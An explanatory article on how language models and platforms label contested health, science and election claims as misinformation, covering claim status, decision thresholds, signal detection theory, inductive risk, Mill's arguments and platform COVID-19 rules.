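# Language models labelling contested health, science and election claims as misinformation

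## What it means to label a claim as misinformation

A misinformation label is a judgment, attached to a post, that the post's claim is false or misleading. Social media companies began using such labels on a large scale in 2020, for posts about COVID-19 and that year's US election, and relied on professional fact-checkers and their own moderators to decide which posts to label. Large language models now make some of these judgments. They are programs, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learn from enormous quantities of text to answer questions and follow written instructions. Users ask them whether a post is true, and companies are trying them out as moderators. However, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports that simpler machine-learning classifiers are the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, and that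 few language models yet do the job independently.

Many posts are easy to judge, but contested claims are harder. These are empirical claims on which informed people or competent bodies disagree at a given date, such as where the pandemic began or whether a new vaccine has a rare side effect. Labelling one as misinformation is a judgement about the evidence on a particular day, and that evidence may look different a year later.

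### Misinformation and disinformation

Researchers do not agree on a definition of misinformation. *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the National Academies in the United States, cites a review of health research that counted 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms. The committee defined misinformation as information that asserts or implies claims "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time". It left out intent because intent is a property of the person who posts a claim, not of the claim itself. It also left out harm, partly because researchers still dispute how much harm misinformation does. Because the definition refers to the evidence "at the time", the same sentence can be misinformation in one year and not in another.

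The National Academies define disinformation as misinformation that people spread knowing it is false. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* defines misinformation as false information shared without meaning harm, disinformation as false information knowingly shared to cause harm, and "mal-information" as genuine information, often private, shared to cause harm. A falsehood that someone knowingly spreads for what they believe is a good cause is therefore disinformation under the National Academies' definition but not under the Council of Europe's.

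Whether an author knew a claim was false matters little for labelling, since a post rarely reveals what its author knew. Potential harm matters more, because platforms often write their rules around it. A false claim that nobody could act on may therefore break no rule.

### What a moderator can do with a post

A moderator who doubts a post can leave it up, add context, label it as false, show it to fewer people, remove it, or suspend the account behind it. *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* (Karami, 2025) sorts the active measures into informing, reduction and removal. Adding context and labelling a post as false both count as informing, but only the second is a judgement about the post itself. TikTok added banners linking to authoritative information to posts about COVID-19 vaccines, without judging any individual post. Facebook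 did judge individual posts when it put a click-through warning over those that fact-checkers had debunked.

Reduction, by contrast, involves no public statement about a post. The platform moves the post down its users' feeds, and the author may never notice. Platforms also combine measures. Before the 2020 election, Twitter put warnings on some tweets and also stopped users from liking them, or from retweeting them without adding a comment. The EU's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, also counts cutting off a post's advertising income as moderation.

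Labels make up a small share of the moderation actions that platforms report in the EU. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) found that, of the actions platforms reported under the Digital Services Act, 55% were removals of content, 25% were demotions and 15% were account suspensions, which leaves about 5% for everything else, including labels. Those figures cover every kind of rule-breaking, so the share of labels could be quite different for misinformation alone.

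### Answering, judging and acting

Studies of language models tend to conflate answering a question about a claim, giving a verdict on a post, and deciding what happens to the post. A 2022 headline shows how these tasks differ. The Washington Post reported that vaccinated people made up a majority of COVID deaths, which was true because the vast majority of the most vulnerable people had been vaccinated by then. Opponents of vaccination shared the headline as evidence that vaccines did not work.

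When a user asks about the headline, a model can say yes and then explain why the number misleads. If it has to choose a verdict from a short list, both "true" and "misleading" would be defensible. Deciding what happens to the post also depends on the platform's rules, the likely harm and the consequences of a wrong decision. *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) argues that people may not agree on the correct decision in such hard cases, so accuracy scores are not very informative. It argues that the quality of the reasons and the chance to take part in the decision matter more.

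Results from one task therefore may not apply to another, and even the form of the request can affect them. *CANDY* (2025), a test on Chinese misinformation, found that models often accepted a plausible falsehood as fact when explaining it, and that they made up noticeably less when the researchers rephrased the claim as a question.

A model without web search works only from its training text. It has no information published after that text ends, and its answer on a disputed claim roughly reflects the position that prevailed in the text. With search, a program runs queries and gives the model the pages it finds, and the model answers from those pages as well as from its training. This usually helps. *ClaimCheck* (2025) collected figures in which OpenAI's GPT-4o alone matched the reference verdict on 53.2% of a set of real claims, while a system that gave the same model stored web articles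 reached 72.4%.

How much web search helps a model judge a claim depends on what the search finds. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 models could reproduce the verdicts of the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, which uses a six-point scale, on more than 6,000 claims. The study scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for finding the claims that belong under each label without putting others there. Ordinary models with no outside help scored about 0.1 to 0.3, and web search brought moderate gains. The best model reached 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, but each summary included the verdict, so the models mostly had to recognise the right article and copy its conclusion. These models are now old, and newer ones may well search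 better. The dependence on a finished fact-check is a more lasting worry, because there usually isn't one when someone first posts a contested claim.

A model may also be given a policy prompt, which contains a platform's written moderation rules. Without one, a model asked whether a post is misinformation has to rely on whatever mixture of those 75 definitions it absorbed in training. With one, it judges whether the post breaks the rules. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines this task as estimating the probability that content C violates policy P, which is different from the probability that C is false. A rule can forbid a claim whose truth is still open, so a model can correctly flag the claim under that rule without establishing anything about the evidence.

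Some products are designed to separate classifying a post from acting on it. The model described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) takes a policy and a post and returns a classification with its reasoning. The developer then decides what action to take, if any.

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) warn in *Policy-as-Prompt* that even replacing paragraphs with bullet points in a policy prompt can change a model's decisions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) found that adding detailed rules to bare label descriptions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and brought their decisions closer to those of human reviewers. They studied sexual, violent and abusive content on Bluesky, which a reviewer can usually judge from the post alone. The finding may not transfer to misinformation, because judging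 it depends on facts outside the post. Neumann and colleagues add that a platform's rules are only one layer of instruction, ranking below the rules of the company that built the model. They conclude that models should assist human moderators and that users should be able to contest the result.

### False, unsupported, open and misleading

The status of a claim is how the evidence on it stands at a given date. A refuted claim is contradicted by the evidence and can rightly be called "false"; the National Academies give the claim that vaccines cause autism as their example. An unsupported claim lacks good evidence in its favour, but there is no decisive evidence against it. A claim is open, or unresolved, when the evidence is too thin or too divided to decide between it and a serious rival. The most common mistake is probably to label an unsupported claim "false". Early in an outbreak, a lack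 of evidence is a very weak reason to reject a claim, because nobody has had time to investigate it.

"Misleading" describes a post's effect on its readers. The vaccine-deaths headline misled some people and informed others. For this reason, the National Academies want evidence that readers came away with a false belief before anyone calls a statement misleading. That standard is hard for a model to meet when it sees only a single post and not how readers understood it.

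Tests of language models rarely separate these categories. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), the set of claims behind the *ClaimCheck* figures, does so better than most, with four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. But the last verdict covers both honest disagreement between sources and technically true claims that leave out important context, and 87.5% of the claims in the test portion are labelled supported or refuted. DeVerna and colleagues let their models answer "Not Enough Information" but left those answers out of the main score because PolitiFact has no equivalent verdict. *Fact-check?* (2026), which had a search-based system check posts, told it to use "cannot determine" only for posts with no checkable central claim or no evidence. An open claim with evidence on both sides meets neither condition, so the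 system has to choose a side.

Models can fail to label false claims as false, and they can also label true claims as false. In *LiveFact* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read evidence that explicitly contradicted each of 1,390 fake claims. It called 83.24% of them fake and 0.22% real, and the paper attributes most of the remaining errors to excessive caution. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) reports that two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled 68–70% of true claims false on one version of a verdict task. The two papers used different claims, models and instructions, so comparing them cannot show what causes either error, but it does suggest that no single correction, towards boldness or caution, would suit every model.

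People also confuse the status of a claim with differences in values and with official positions. American doctors have argued for years over whether breast-cancer screening should start at 40 or 50, and each camp has accused the other of misinformation or unethical advice. The data can support either age, depending on how one weighs missed cancers against false alarms. An official position is what a government agency or international body says about a claim. It usually matches the evidence, and a moderator with no expertise in virology is right to give it weight. But it is an institution's report on the evidence, and institutions can lag behind the evidence, overstate it or yield to pressure.

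### How a claim's standing changes

Because status and official position can move separately, a label can go out of date in several ways.

- **An open hypothesis that people treat as refuted, and later reopen.** Facebook removed posts calling the coronavirus man-made from February 2021 and stopped in May, as the question of a laboratory origin came back into serious discussion.
- **Official advice that evidence overtakes.** The World Health Organization told the public in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne, and the scientific consensus later moved to airborne spread.
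- **A suspected effect that later studies confirm.** Doctors reported heart inflammation in some young men after mRNA vaccination in early 2021, and regulators went on to add a warning about this rare effect.
- **An official position that changes without new evidence.** In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page to cast doubt on the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, though no new finding had altered the research.

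In early 2020 nobody knew whether hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, helped against COVID-19. Within months, trials showed that it did not. A moderator who labelled as false the claim that it helped in March 2020 would have been right only by luck, because the evidence did not yet exist. A year later the same label would have been justified. Moderators therefore have no reason to keep treating a claim as open just because it once was. Whether a label later proves correct is also a poor guide to whether it was justified when applied.

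### One post, three readings

Suppose a post says only that the virus "came from a lab". It might mean that researchers were keeping or studying a natural virus and it escaped by accident. No investigation has confirmed this or ruled it out, so a "false" label would be a mistake. If the post presents the leak as proven, a moderator can at most add a note that the question remains unsettled.

The claim that COVID-19 came from a lab might mean that scientists engineered the virus. This reading adds a claim about how the virus came to exist, which changes the verdict. Most US intelligence agencies judged in 2021, with low confidence, that the virus was probably not engineered, so "unsupported" fits better than "false".

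The claim might also mean that someone built the virus as a weapon, which adds an assertion about purpose. The same agencies agreed that this had not happened, so it is fair to label this version "false" based on the weight of the evidence.

All three readings put the virus in a laboratory, but evidence that it was not a weapon does not rule out an accident. A model with web search could easily find a sound debunking of the bioweapon story and wrongly apply it to a post that never mentioned weapons. The rest of the author's account may show which reading was meant. The sample prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* includes the user's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts, whereas many tests give the model only a sentence. If the meaning is still unclear, the author has claimed only that the virus came from a laboratory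 in some way. A moderator who is worried about the weapon reading can write "there is no good evidence that the virus was a weapon", which corrects that belief without saying that the accident claim is false.

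## How strong the evidence must be before a label does more good than harm

Moderators usually have some doubt about whether a claim is false, even when they know exactly what the post is claiming. If they waited for certainty, they would label almost nothing, but labelling every doubtful claim would mark many true ones as misinformation. Doctors have the same problem when they must choose a treatment before the diagnosis is certain. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A doctor may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because malaria can kill quickly, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy, because it is so toxic.

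### The decision threshold

Let q be the probability that a claim is false, given the evidence on the day. Labelling a false claim averts some harm, of size B. Labelling a true claim does some damage, of size C, for instance by turning people away from good advice. Leaving the post alone counts as zero. The expected value of a label is then q × B − (1 − q) × C. This is positive when q × B is larger than (1 − q) × C, and rearranging gives the rule: label the claim when

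q > C / (B + C)

If B is 4 and C is 6, the decision threshold is 0.6. Only the ratio of B to C matters, so values of 40 and 60 give the same threshold. If B is nine times C, the threshold falls to 0.1.

The formula is an old one in medicine. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy patient. Multiplying top and bottom by H gives the equivalent H / (B + H). Machine-learning researchers study decisions in which different errors carry different penalties under the name "cost-sensitive learning", as in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

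A moderator can usually add a context note instead. Suppose a note averts less harm than a label (2 instead of 4) but also does much less damage to a true claim (1 instead of 6). The note is better than nothing once q passes 1/3. The label is better than the note when 4q − 6(1 − q) is larger than 2q − (1 − q), which simplifies to 7q > 5, or q above about 0.71. With these invented numbers, the expected values are:

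| Probability that the claim is false | Leave alone | Context note | "False" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.40 | −4.00 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1.70 | 3.00 |

Offering the note raises the threshold for labelling from 0.6 to 0.71. At 0.65, a label would do some good, but the note would do more. A study in which a model can only label a post or leave it alone may therefore find more labelling than the same model would do on a platform that also had notes.

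### Where the formula can mislead

Taken literally, the formula can recommend labels that are probably wrong. Suppose a post praises an untested drug, and people who believe it may refuse a treatment that works. If B were 50 and C were 6, the threshold would be about 0.11, so a moderator would label the claim "false" even if it was 85% likely to be true. That is hard to defend, because a label is a statement as well as an action. Serious harm can justify adding a note or slowing a post's spread on fairly weak evidence, but it does not make the claim more likely to be false. Labelling a claim "false" should probably require a minimum standard of evidence that does not fall as the stakes rise.

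High stakes do not always lower the threshold for labelling, because a missed falsehood and a mislabelled truth about health can both cause deaths. If the two harms grow in proportion, the threshold stays the same. In March 2020, for example, a "false" label on a post saying that COVID-19 was airborne would have matched the World Health Organization's advice, but it might have discouraged people from opening windows.

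C should also include the later harm from a wrong label. Readers who learn that a platform labelled a true claim false may ignore its next label, which reduces the benefit of labelling other posts. This harm is hard to measure, and it may be larger for models than for people, because a model can make the same mistake on every post that repeats the claim, whereas a tired human moderator may misjudge one post.

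The decision also depends on how soon better evidence will arrive and how quickly the post could do harm. Suppose q is 0.5 and a trial will settle the question within a week. With B at 4 and C at 6, labelling now has an expected value of −1. Waiting, and labelling only if the claim proves false, would be worth 2 if the late label still averted all the harm. If most people see the post on its first day and the late label averts only 1 unit of harm, waiting is worth 0.5, the same as adding a note at once. Adding the note now and replacing it when the result arrives would probably be better than either. But if the post could kill people within the week, the moderator has to decide on the evidence available.

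The formula also requires that q and B measure separate things. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that it fails when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment aims to prevent, as with recurrent blood clots, because the calculation then counts the event twice. A similar error can occur in moderation. If a platform's policy prompt defines misinformation as falsehood likely to cause harm, the probability that a post breaks the rule already includes the harm, so lowering the threshold because the harm is serious would count it again.

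Finally, the model's probabilities must be calibrated, so that about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% chance of being false turn out to be false. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that an overconfident model acts too often, as if someone had moved its threshold. For example, a model might give an 80% chance of being false to each claim in a group where only half are false. With a threshold of 60%, it would label all of them, while a calibrated model would label none.

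### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a platform tests two models on 1,000 false claims and 1,000 true ones. The first flags 95% of the false claims and 40% of the true ones. The second flags 60% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. Both are right on 1,550 of the 2,000 claims, an accuracy of 77.5%, but the first would wrongly flag 400 true claims and miss 50 false ones, while the second would wrongly flag 50 and miss 400.

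Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, separates what these models have in common from what differs. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a judge tells false claims from true ones. The criterion, written c, is how readily the judge calls a claim false. With H for the share of false claims flagged and F for the share of true claims flagged, the formulas are

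d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of labels on AI-generated images, uses the same formulas to separate the two abilities that accuracy mixes together. It treats true claims as the signal, so its criterion has the opposite sign. The formulas assume that a judge's suspicion of true claims and of false claims follows two bell curves of equal width.

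For the suspicious model, z(0.95) is about 1.64 and z(0.40) is about −0.25, so d′ is about 1.9 and c is about −0.7. The lenient model has the same d′, but its c is about +0.7. The two models are equally good at telling true claims from false ones, but the suspicious model flags a claim on much weaker signs that it is false.

Which model is better depends on B and C. If B is 4 and C is 6, the suspicious model's labels on the 2,000 claims are worth 1,400 and the lenient model's 2,100. If B is 6 and C is 4, the suspicious model's labels are worth 4,100 and the lenient model's 3,400. A company that picks the more accurate model is in effect treating the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

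Test sets often contain equal numbers of true and false claims, but real feeds may not. If 100 posts in 1,000 were false, the suspicious model would flag 455 posts, of which 360 would be true. The lenient model would flag 105, of which 45 would be true. The suspicious model would then be better only if B were more than nine times C.

Instructions can change a model's criterion (how readily it calls a claim false) without improving its discrimination (how well it tells true claims from false ones). *Beyond Belief* (2026) gave three open models warnings or example messages before they judged misinformation, and most of these changed the criterion more than discrimination. On Llama 3.1 8B, even an unrelated message shifted the criterion by about 0.3 and left discrimination almost unchanged. A few interventions did improve discrimination. For example, on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a sceptical instruction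 without examples raised it by 0.094 from 0.726, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So when a new prompt makes a model catch more falsehoods, developers need to check how many more true claims it also flags.

Telling a model how common false claims are may not correct its threshold for labelling them either. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts, and told them what share came from AI. Most models trained to be assistants overreacted to that figure, while raw models without this training underreacted. Judging authorship is different from judging truth, so this result is only a reason to test for the same problem in content moderation.

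An average criterion can also hide political bias. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, which applies signal detection theory to people, treats "myside bias" as a source of error separate from low sensitivity and from a generally low bar for believing things. A model that was quick to flag one party's election claims and slow to flag the other's could have an average criterion of zero. Researchers would need to calculate the criterion separately for each party's claims to detect this.

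### Can an expert leave the values to someone else?

B and C are value judgements, because they weigh one kind of harm against another. A company might hope to keep them out of its model by limiting its output to facts and letting people decide what to do. Philosophers of science have debated a version of this idea since the 1950s. They call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

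In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Rudner argues that scientists make value judgements as part of their job. That job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how ethically serious a mistake would be. His example is that anyone would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

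Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agrees that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concludes that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That might be good enough to vaccinate a pet monkey but not a child. If a scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Using the strictest standard for everyone would keep the vaccine from the monkey for no good reason. Jeffrey wants the scientist to report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each apply their own standard.

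Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so still has to make a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view does not much resemble ordinary science, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a probability beside them. Rudner's reply looks weaker than his main argument, because accepting a false hypothesis can easily change people's decisions, while a slight error in a probability often does not.

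Jeffrey's proposal does not remove the value judgement from moderation. Even if scientists never accept hypotheses, a moderator must decide what to do with a post, and labelling its claim "false" means acting on a hypothesis. But his objection to a single verdict applies strongly to labels. A post about heart inflammation after vaccination reaches both young men, who have a higher risk of that side effect, and pensioners, who are in far more danger from COVID-19. A note giving the size of the risk for each group would serve both better than a single verdict.

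In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas gives two reasons why reporting probabilities would not be enough. First, people treat scientists as authorities, so what scientists say has foreseeable effects, for which they share responsibility. Second, scientists make many uncertain choices before they reach a probability, and the people who use the result never see those choices.

Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in rats. Pathologists examined the same liver slides three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The third time, in 1990, seven experts disagreed about some of the slides and settled them by majority vote. Counting every doubtful growth as a tumour makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while counting none may leave the public unprotected. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would usually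 help, but at the higher doses the liver damage visible on the slides showed which rats they were.

Jeffrey could answer that the pathologists should have reported the doubtful slides separately. That would work for a few slides, but less well for a language model with web search, whose probability depends on how it interprets the post, which pages it relies on and how much weight it gives an early study. A platform can ask to see the sources and the main doubts, but no reader could check every choice. Douglas therefore seems right that a reported probability can contain value judgements, though the probability can still be useful.

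She also sets two limits on the argument. First, the consequences of error matter little when there is almost no chance of error, so a model has no reason to treat the claim that vaccines cause autism as delicate. Second, values may affect how much evidence someone demands, but they are never evidence themselves, so in the formula they belong in B and C, not in q. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because public decisions differ from private ones. A platform's labels resemble public decisions, since one decision applies to everybody.

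### Mill and the assumption of infallibility

Mill would object to the formula whatever numbers were used, at least where the action is removal. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that nobody is infallible and that whole ages have held opinions that later ages found absurd. People who refuse to let others hear an opinion because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as if it were absolute. They also destroy their grounds for being sure, because a person can rely on a belief only if others have been free to attack it and have failed. He adds that even a false opinion has value, because arguing against it gives people a clearer grasp of the truth.

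Mill sees a great difference between acting on a belief that has survived every challenge and assuming the belief is true in order to prevent a challenge. He draws this distinction to answer the objection that governments levy taxes and go to war on fallible judgement, so they should be free to suppress dangerous errors on the same basis.

His claim about infallibility seems too strong. A moderator who removes posts at a q of 0.99 can admit that about one removal in a hundred will be a mistake, and so does not claim to be infallible. His point about correction still holds. Removal can hide the argument that would have revealed the mistake, which adds to C. In the invented example, suppose removing a false claim averts 5 units of harm, slightly more than a label, but removing a true one causes 20. Removal then beats the label only when q is above about 0.93.

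Mill defines assuming infallibility as deciding a question for other people "without allowing them to hear what can be said on the contrary side", not as feeling sure of the answer. A label alone does not do this, because readers can still see the post and argue with it. Mill also writes that few facts can tell their own story without comments to bring out their meaning, which is a fair description of what a context note does for a true but confusing headline. His argument against assuming infallibility applies more strongly when the label also causes the platform to show the post to far fewer people, because then most people never hear the claim.

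Discussion may also be too slow to prevent harm. Ganapini (2023), in *Beyond Harm*, gives the example of a false cry of "fire!" in a crowded theatre, which can hurt people before anyone can correct it. She thinks platforms may be able to deal with less immediate harm through fact-checks and replies.

Mill's argument also applies when a platform removes a claim for being harmful, whatever its truth, because he holds that whether an opinion is harmful is itself a matter of opinion, as open to dispute as the opinion itself. This is a serious problem for the formula, because B is often its least certain number. Ganapini points out that people who see anti-vaccine posts may refuse vaccines for some other reason, such as distrust of government or loyalty to a political group, and that this prior attitude may be why they see the posts. If so, labelling the posts averts less harm than it appears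 to. A single post also does very little damage, even if thousands together do a lot.

She discusses a case from July 2020, when Twitter removed a post, reshared by Donald Trump, that falsely claimed there was a cure for COVID-19. Twitter feared that people would stop wearing masks. They might have stopped because they believed in the cure, or because sharing the post signalled that Trump's supporters did not wear masks. A label saying that no cure exists would address the false belief but might not weaken the signal. So two moderators could agree that the claim was false and still disagree widely about B. Surveys can measure which posts the public would remove, but not how much harm those posts cause.

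Mill would want that disagreement to be public. A platform can at least publish its assumptions about harm and let people dispute them, as it can with the evidence on a claim.

### What a model's choices reveal about its values

A label shows only that the model's estimated probability that a post is false was above its threshold for labelling. A model that put this probability at 0.9 and had a threshold of 0.6 would label the post, and so would one that put it at 0.3 and had a threshold of 0.2. The first label reflects high confidence that the post is false, while the second reflects a low threshold that gives great weight to the harm a false post could do.

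Even a large set of labels does not solve this. The labels from the suspicious model in the earlier example, with its d′ of 1.9 and c of −0.7, could come from a well-calibrated judge who expects half the claims to be false and labels any claim with more than about a 0.21 probability of being false. They could also come from a judge who uses a threshold of 0.5 but wrongly expects 79% of the claims to be false. So a tendency to call items fake, which some reasoning models have, does not by itself show a preference for preventing harm over protecting debate.

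Asking a model for a probability on its own separates its estimate from its decision. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) first gave models the evidence in a case without mentioning any decision, asked for a probability five times and averaged the answers. In a fresh conversation, they gave the same evidence with the penalty for each error and asked for both a probability and a decision. In one case, the penalty was 100 for supporting a struggling student unnecessarily and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout, so the model should have intervened once the probability of dropping out reached 0.091.

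When the six small open models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Once costs were introduced, their probabilities also shifted by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain, although the evidence had not changed. Reasoning step by step cut the contradictions to 5–8% for three of the models. An unexpected decision from a weaker model may therefore reflect bad arithmetic rather than values.

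Yamin and colleagues also removed one or both costs from some of the problems, so that no decision was justified. When answering directly, the models correctly identified which costs were present or missing in only 11–43% of cases. A moderation policy prompt can easily leave a similar gap by banning "harmful misinformation" without specifying how bad it would be to label a true claim, and a model that gives a decision anyway may be using a threshold that nobody chose.

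Stronger models are more consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, with the stakes described in different ways. For the best models, one stated probability gave the researchers over 90% of the predictive power they got from all the other answers. Weaker models used different thresholds when the wording changed, often requiring a higher probability if the choice was framed as a bet. The results for the strongest models are encouraging, but none of the tasks involved labelling posts.

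A model's stated probability can be misleading. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that the confidence stated by models without extended reasoning was a better predictor of whether they would later withhold an answer than of whether the answer was right. If the same happens in moderation, the number a model gives for q may already include some of its reluctance to act, which the researchers were trying to separate out. Laubrock found a related gap in several raw models. Their internal activity encoded whether a negated sentence was true, in a form that a simple classifier could read, but they did not use this information in their answers. Later training largely fixed the problem.

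*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a model acts on the probabilities it states. Among posts that the model gives a 0.7 chance of being false, the ones it labels may turn out false more often than the ones it leaves alone. If so, its decisions contain information that the stated probability left out, and a consistent decision-maker could not have been acting on 0.7.

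Even from a well-measured threshold, researchers can infer only the ratio of C to B. A threshold of 0.79 means that the model acts as if labelling a true claim were nearly four times as bad as missing a false one. That ratio could have come from concern for open debate, from a company's fear of embarrassment, or from training examples in which human raters disliked blunt verdicts. Researchers could test whether the model responds to stakes at all by changing the stated harm while keeping the evidence fixed. A different policy prompt might also give the same model a different threshold.

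## Platform rules on pandemic, vaccine and election claims since 2020

In 2020 social media companies had to judge millions of posts about a new virus, and few of their moderators could assess a study of how it spread. Most companies therefore treated a health claim as false if it contradicted the World Health Organization (WHO) or a national health agency. For election claims, they waited for word from the officials who count and certify votes. A policy prompt that tells a language model to follow "authoritative sources" works in much the same way, so the platforms' experience can help show where such a rule works and where it fails.

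### Rules that deferred to health agencies

Krishnan, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Coded excerpts illustrating social media platform responses to COVID-19 misinformation*, collected the wording of the large platforms' published rules. The rules of Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X) set particular actions for particular kinds of claim.

| Platform | What the rule covered | Action |
|---|---|---|
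| Facebook | Claims that health authorities considered false and "likely to contribute to imminent physical harm" | Removal |
| Facebook | Other claims that its partner fact-checkers rated false | Warning label and reduced distribution |
| YouTube | Content that "contradicts local health authorities' or the World Health Organization's" medical information | Removal |
| Twitter | Content "demonstrably false or misleading" that could lead to "significant risk of harm" | Removal |
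| Twitter | Misleading or disputed claims with less severe risks | Label or warning |

YouTube's moderators only had to compare a claim with what an agency had published, not decide whether it was true. YouTube also barred videos that disputed how well official distancing guidance worked. Comparing claims with published guidance is quick, and two moderators will usually reach the same answer. But a video that was right when the WHO was wrong would still have broken the rule, and the wording left open what to do when the WHO and a national agency disagreed.

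Facebook removed claims that health authorities judged both false and harmful. Twitter was more permissive of doubt. Its rule covered only claims of fact "expressed in definitive terms", so a post that merely speculated about a treatment was probably allowed. In December 2020, Twitter also announced that it might label "disputed claims" about vaccines but would remove only harmful falsehoods.

Some of the banned claims had been true a year earlier. Facebook's 2021 list included the claim that health authorities do not recommend masks for healthy people, which accurately described WHO and CDC advice in March 2020. A model that applied this list to a post from March 2020 would label an accurate report false.

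*Examining how various social media platforms have responded to COVID-19 misinformation* (2021), the study that this collection accompanies, compared 12 platforms. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter had largely consistent rules, but many of the others were unclear about what they banned and why. LinkedIn, for instance, prohibited "unsupported claims about the virus's origins". Read literally, that rule covers any claim about the origin that lacks good evidence, including claims that may turn out to be true.

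A label could also lead to penalties for the person who posted the claim. Twitter's *Updates to our work on COVID-19 vaccine misinformation* (2021) introduced a strike system in which labels as well as removals could count against an account. The first strike had no further effect. The second and third each locked the account for 12 hours, the fourth locked it for a week, and the fifth led to permanent suspension. In the decision threshold, this raises C, the damage done by labelling a true claim, because a few wrong labels could get someone permanently suspended.

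Rosen (2020), then Facebook's vice-president for integrity, reported in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* that Facebook put warnings on about 50 million posts in April 2020, based on around 7,500 fact-checking articles. Each article led to more than 6,000 warnings on average because software searched for copies of whatever the fact-checkers had debunked, so one mistaken fact-check could mislabel thousands of posts. Rosen also wrote that people who saw the labels went on to view the post only 5% of the time. He gave no figure for similar posts without labels, which would be needed to measure the labels' effect.

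Authors could appeal a fact-checker's rating only to the fact-checker who had given it. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, later declined to change this, arguing in *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* that fact-checkers should spend their limited time on new viral posts rather than on one another's work. When two fact-checkers rated the same post differently, Meta applied the milder rating.

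### The ban on "man-made" virus claims

Facebook began removing debunked claims about COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the WHO and other health organisations, it added more claims to those it would remove, including that vaccines do not work, that catching a disease is safer than being vaccinated against it, that vaccines cause autism, and that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured". Facebook warned that it might take down pages, groups and accounts that repeatedly shared any of these claims.

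On 26 May, 107 days later, Facebook announced that it would no longer remove the claim that COVID-19 was man-made. Rosen's post cited "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and further consultation with health experts. The other three claims stayed on the list.

Facebook followed official opinion both when it banned the claim and when it lifted the ban. Nobody had found decisive evidence about the virus's origin in the meantime, but more officials and scientists were willing to call the question open. At the end of March, the head of the WHO said that all hypotheses remained on the table. In mid-May, 18 scientists published a letter in *Science* asking for a proper investigation of both natural and laboratory origins. Fortune (2021) reported that Facebook made its announcement on the day President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to look into the matter.

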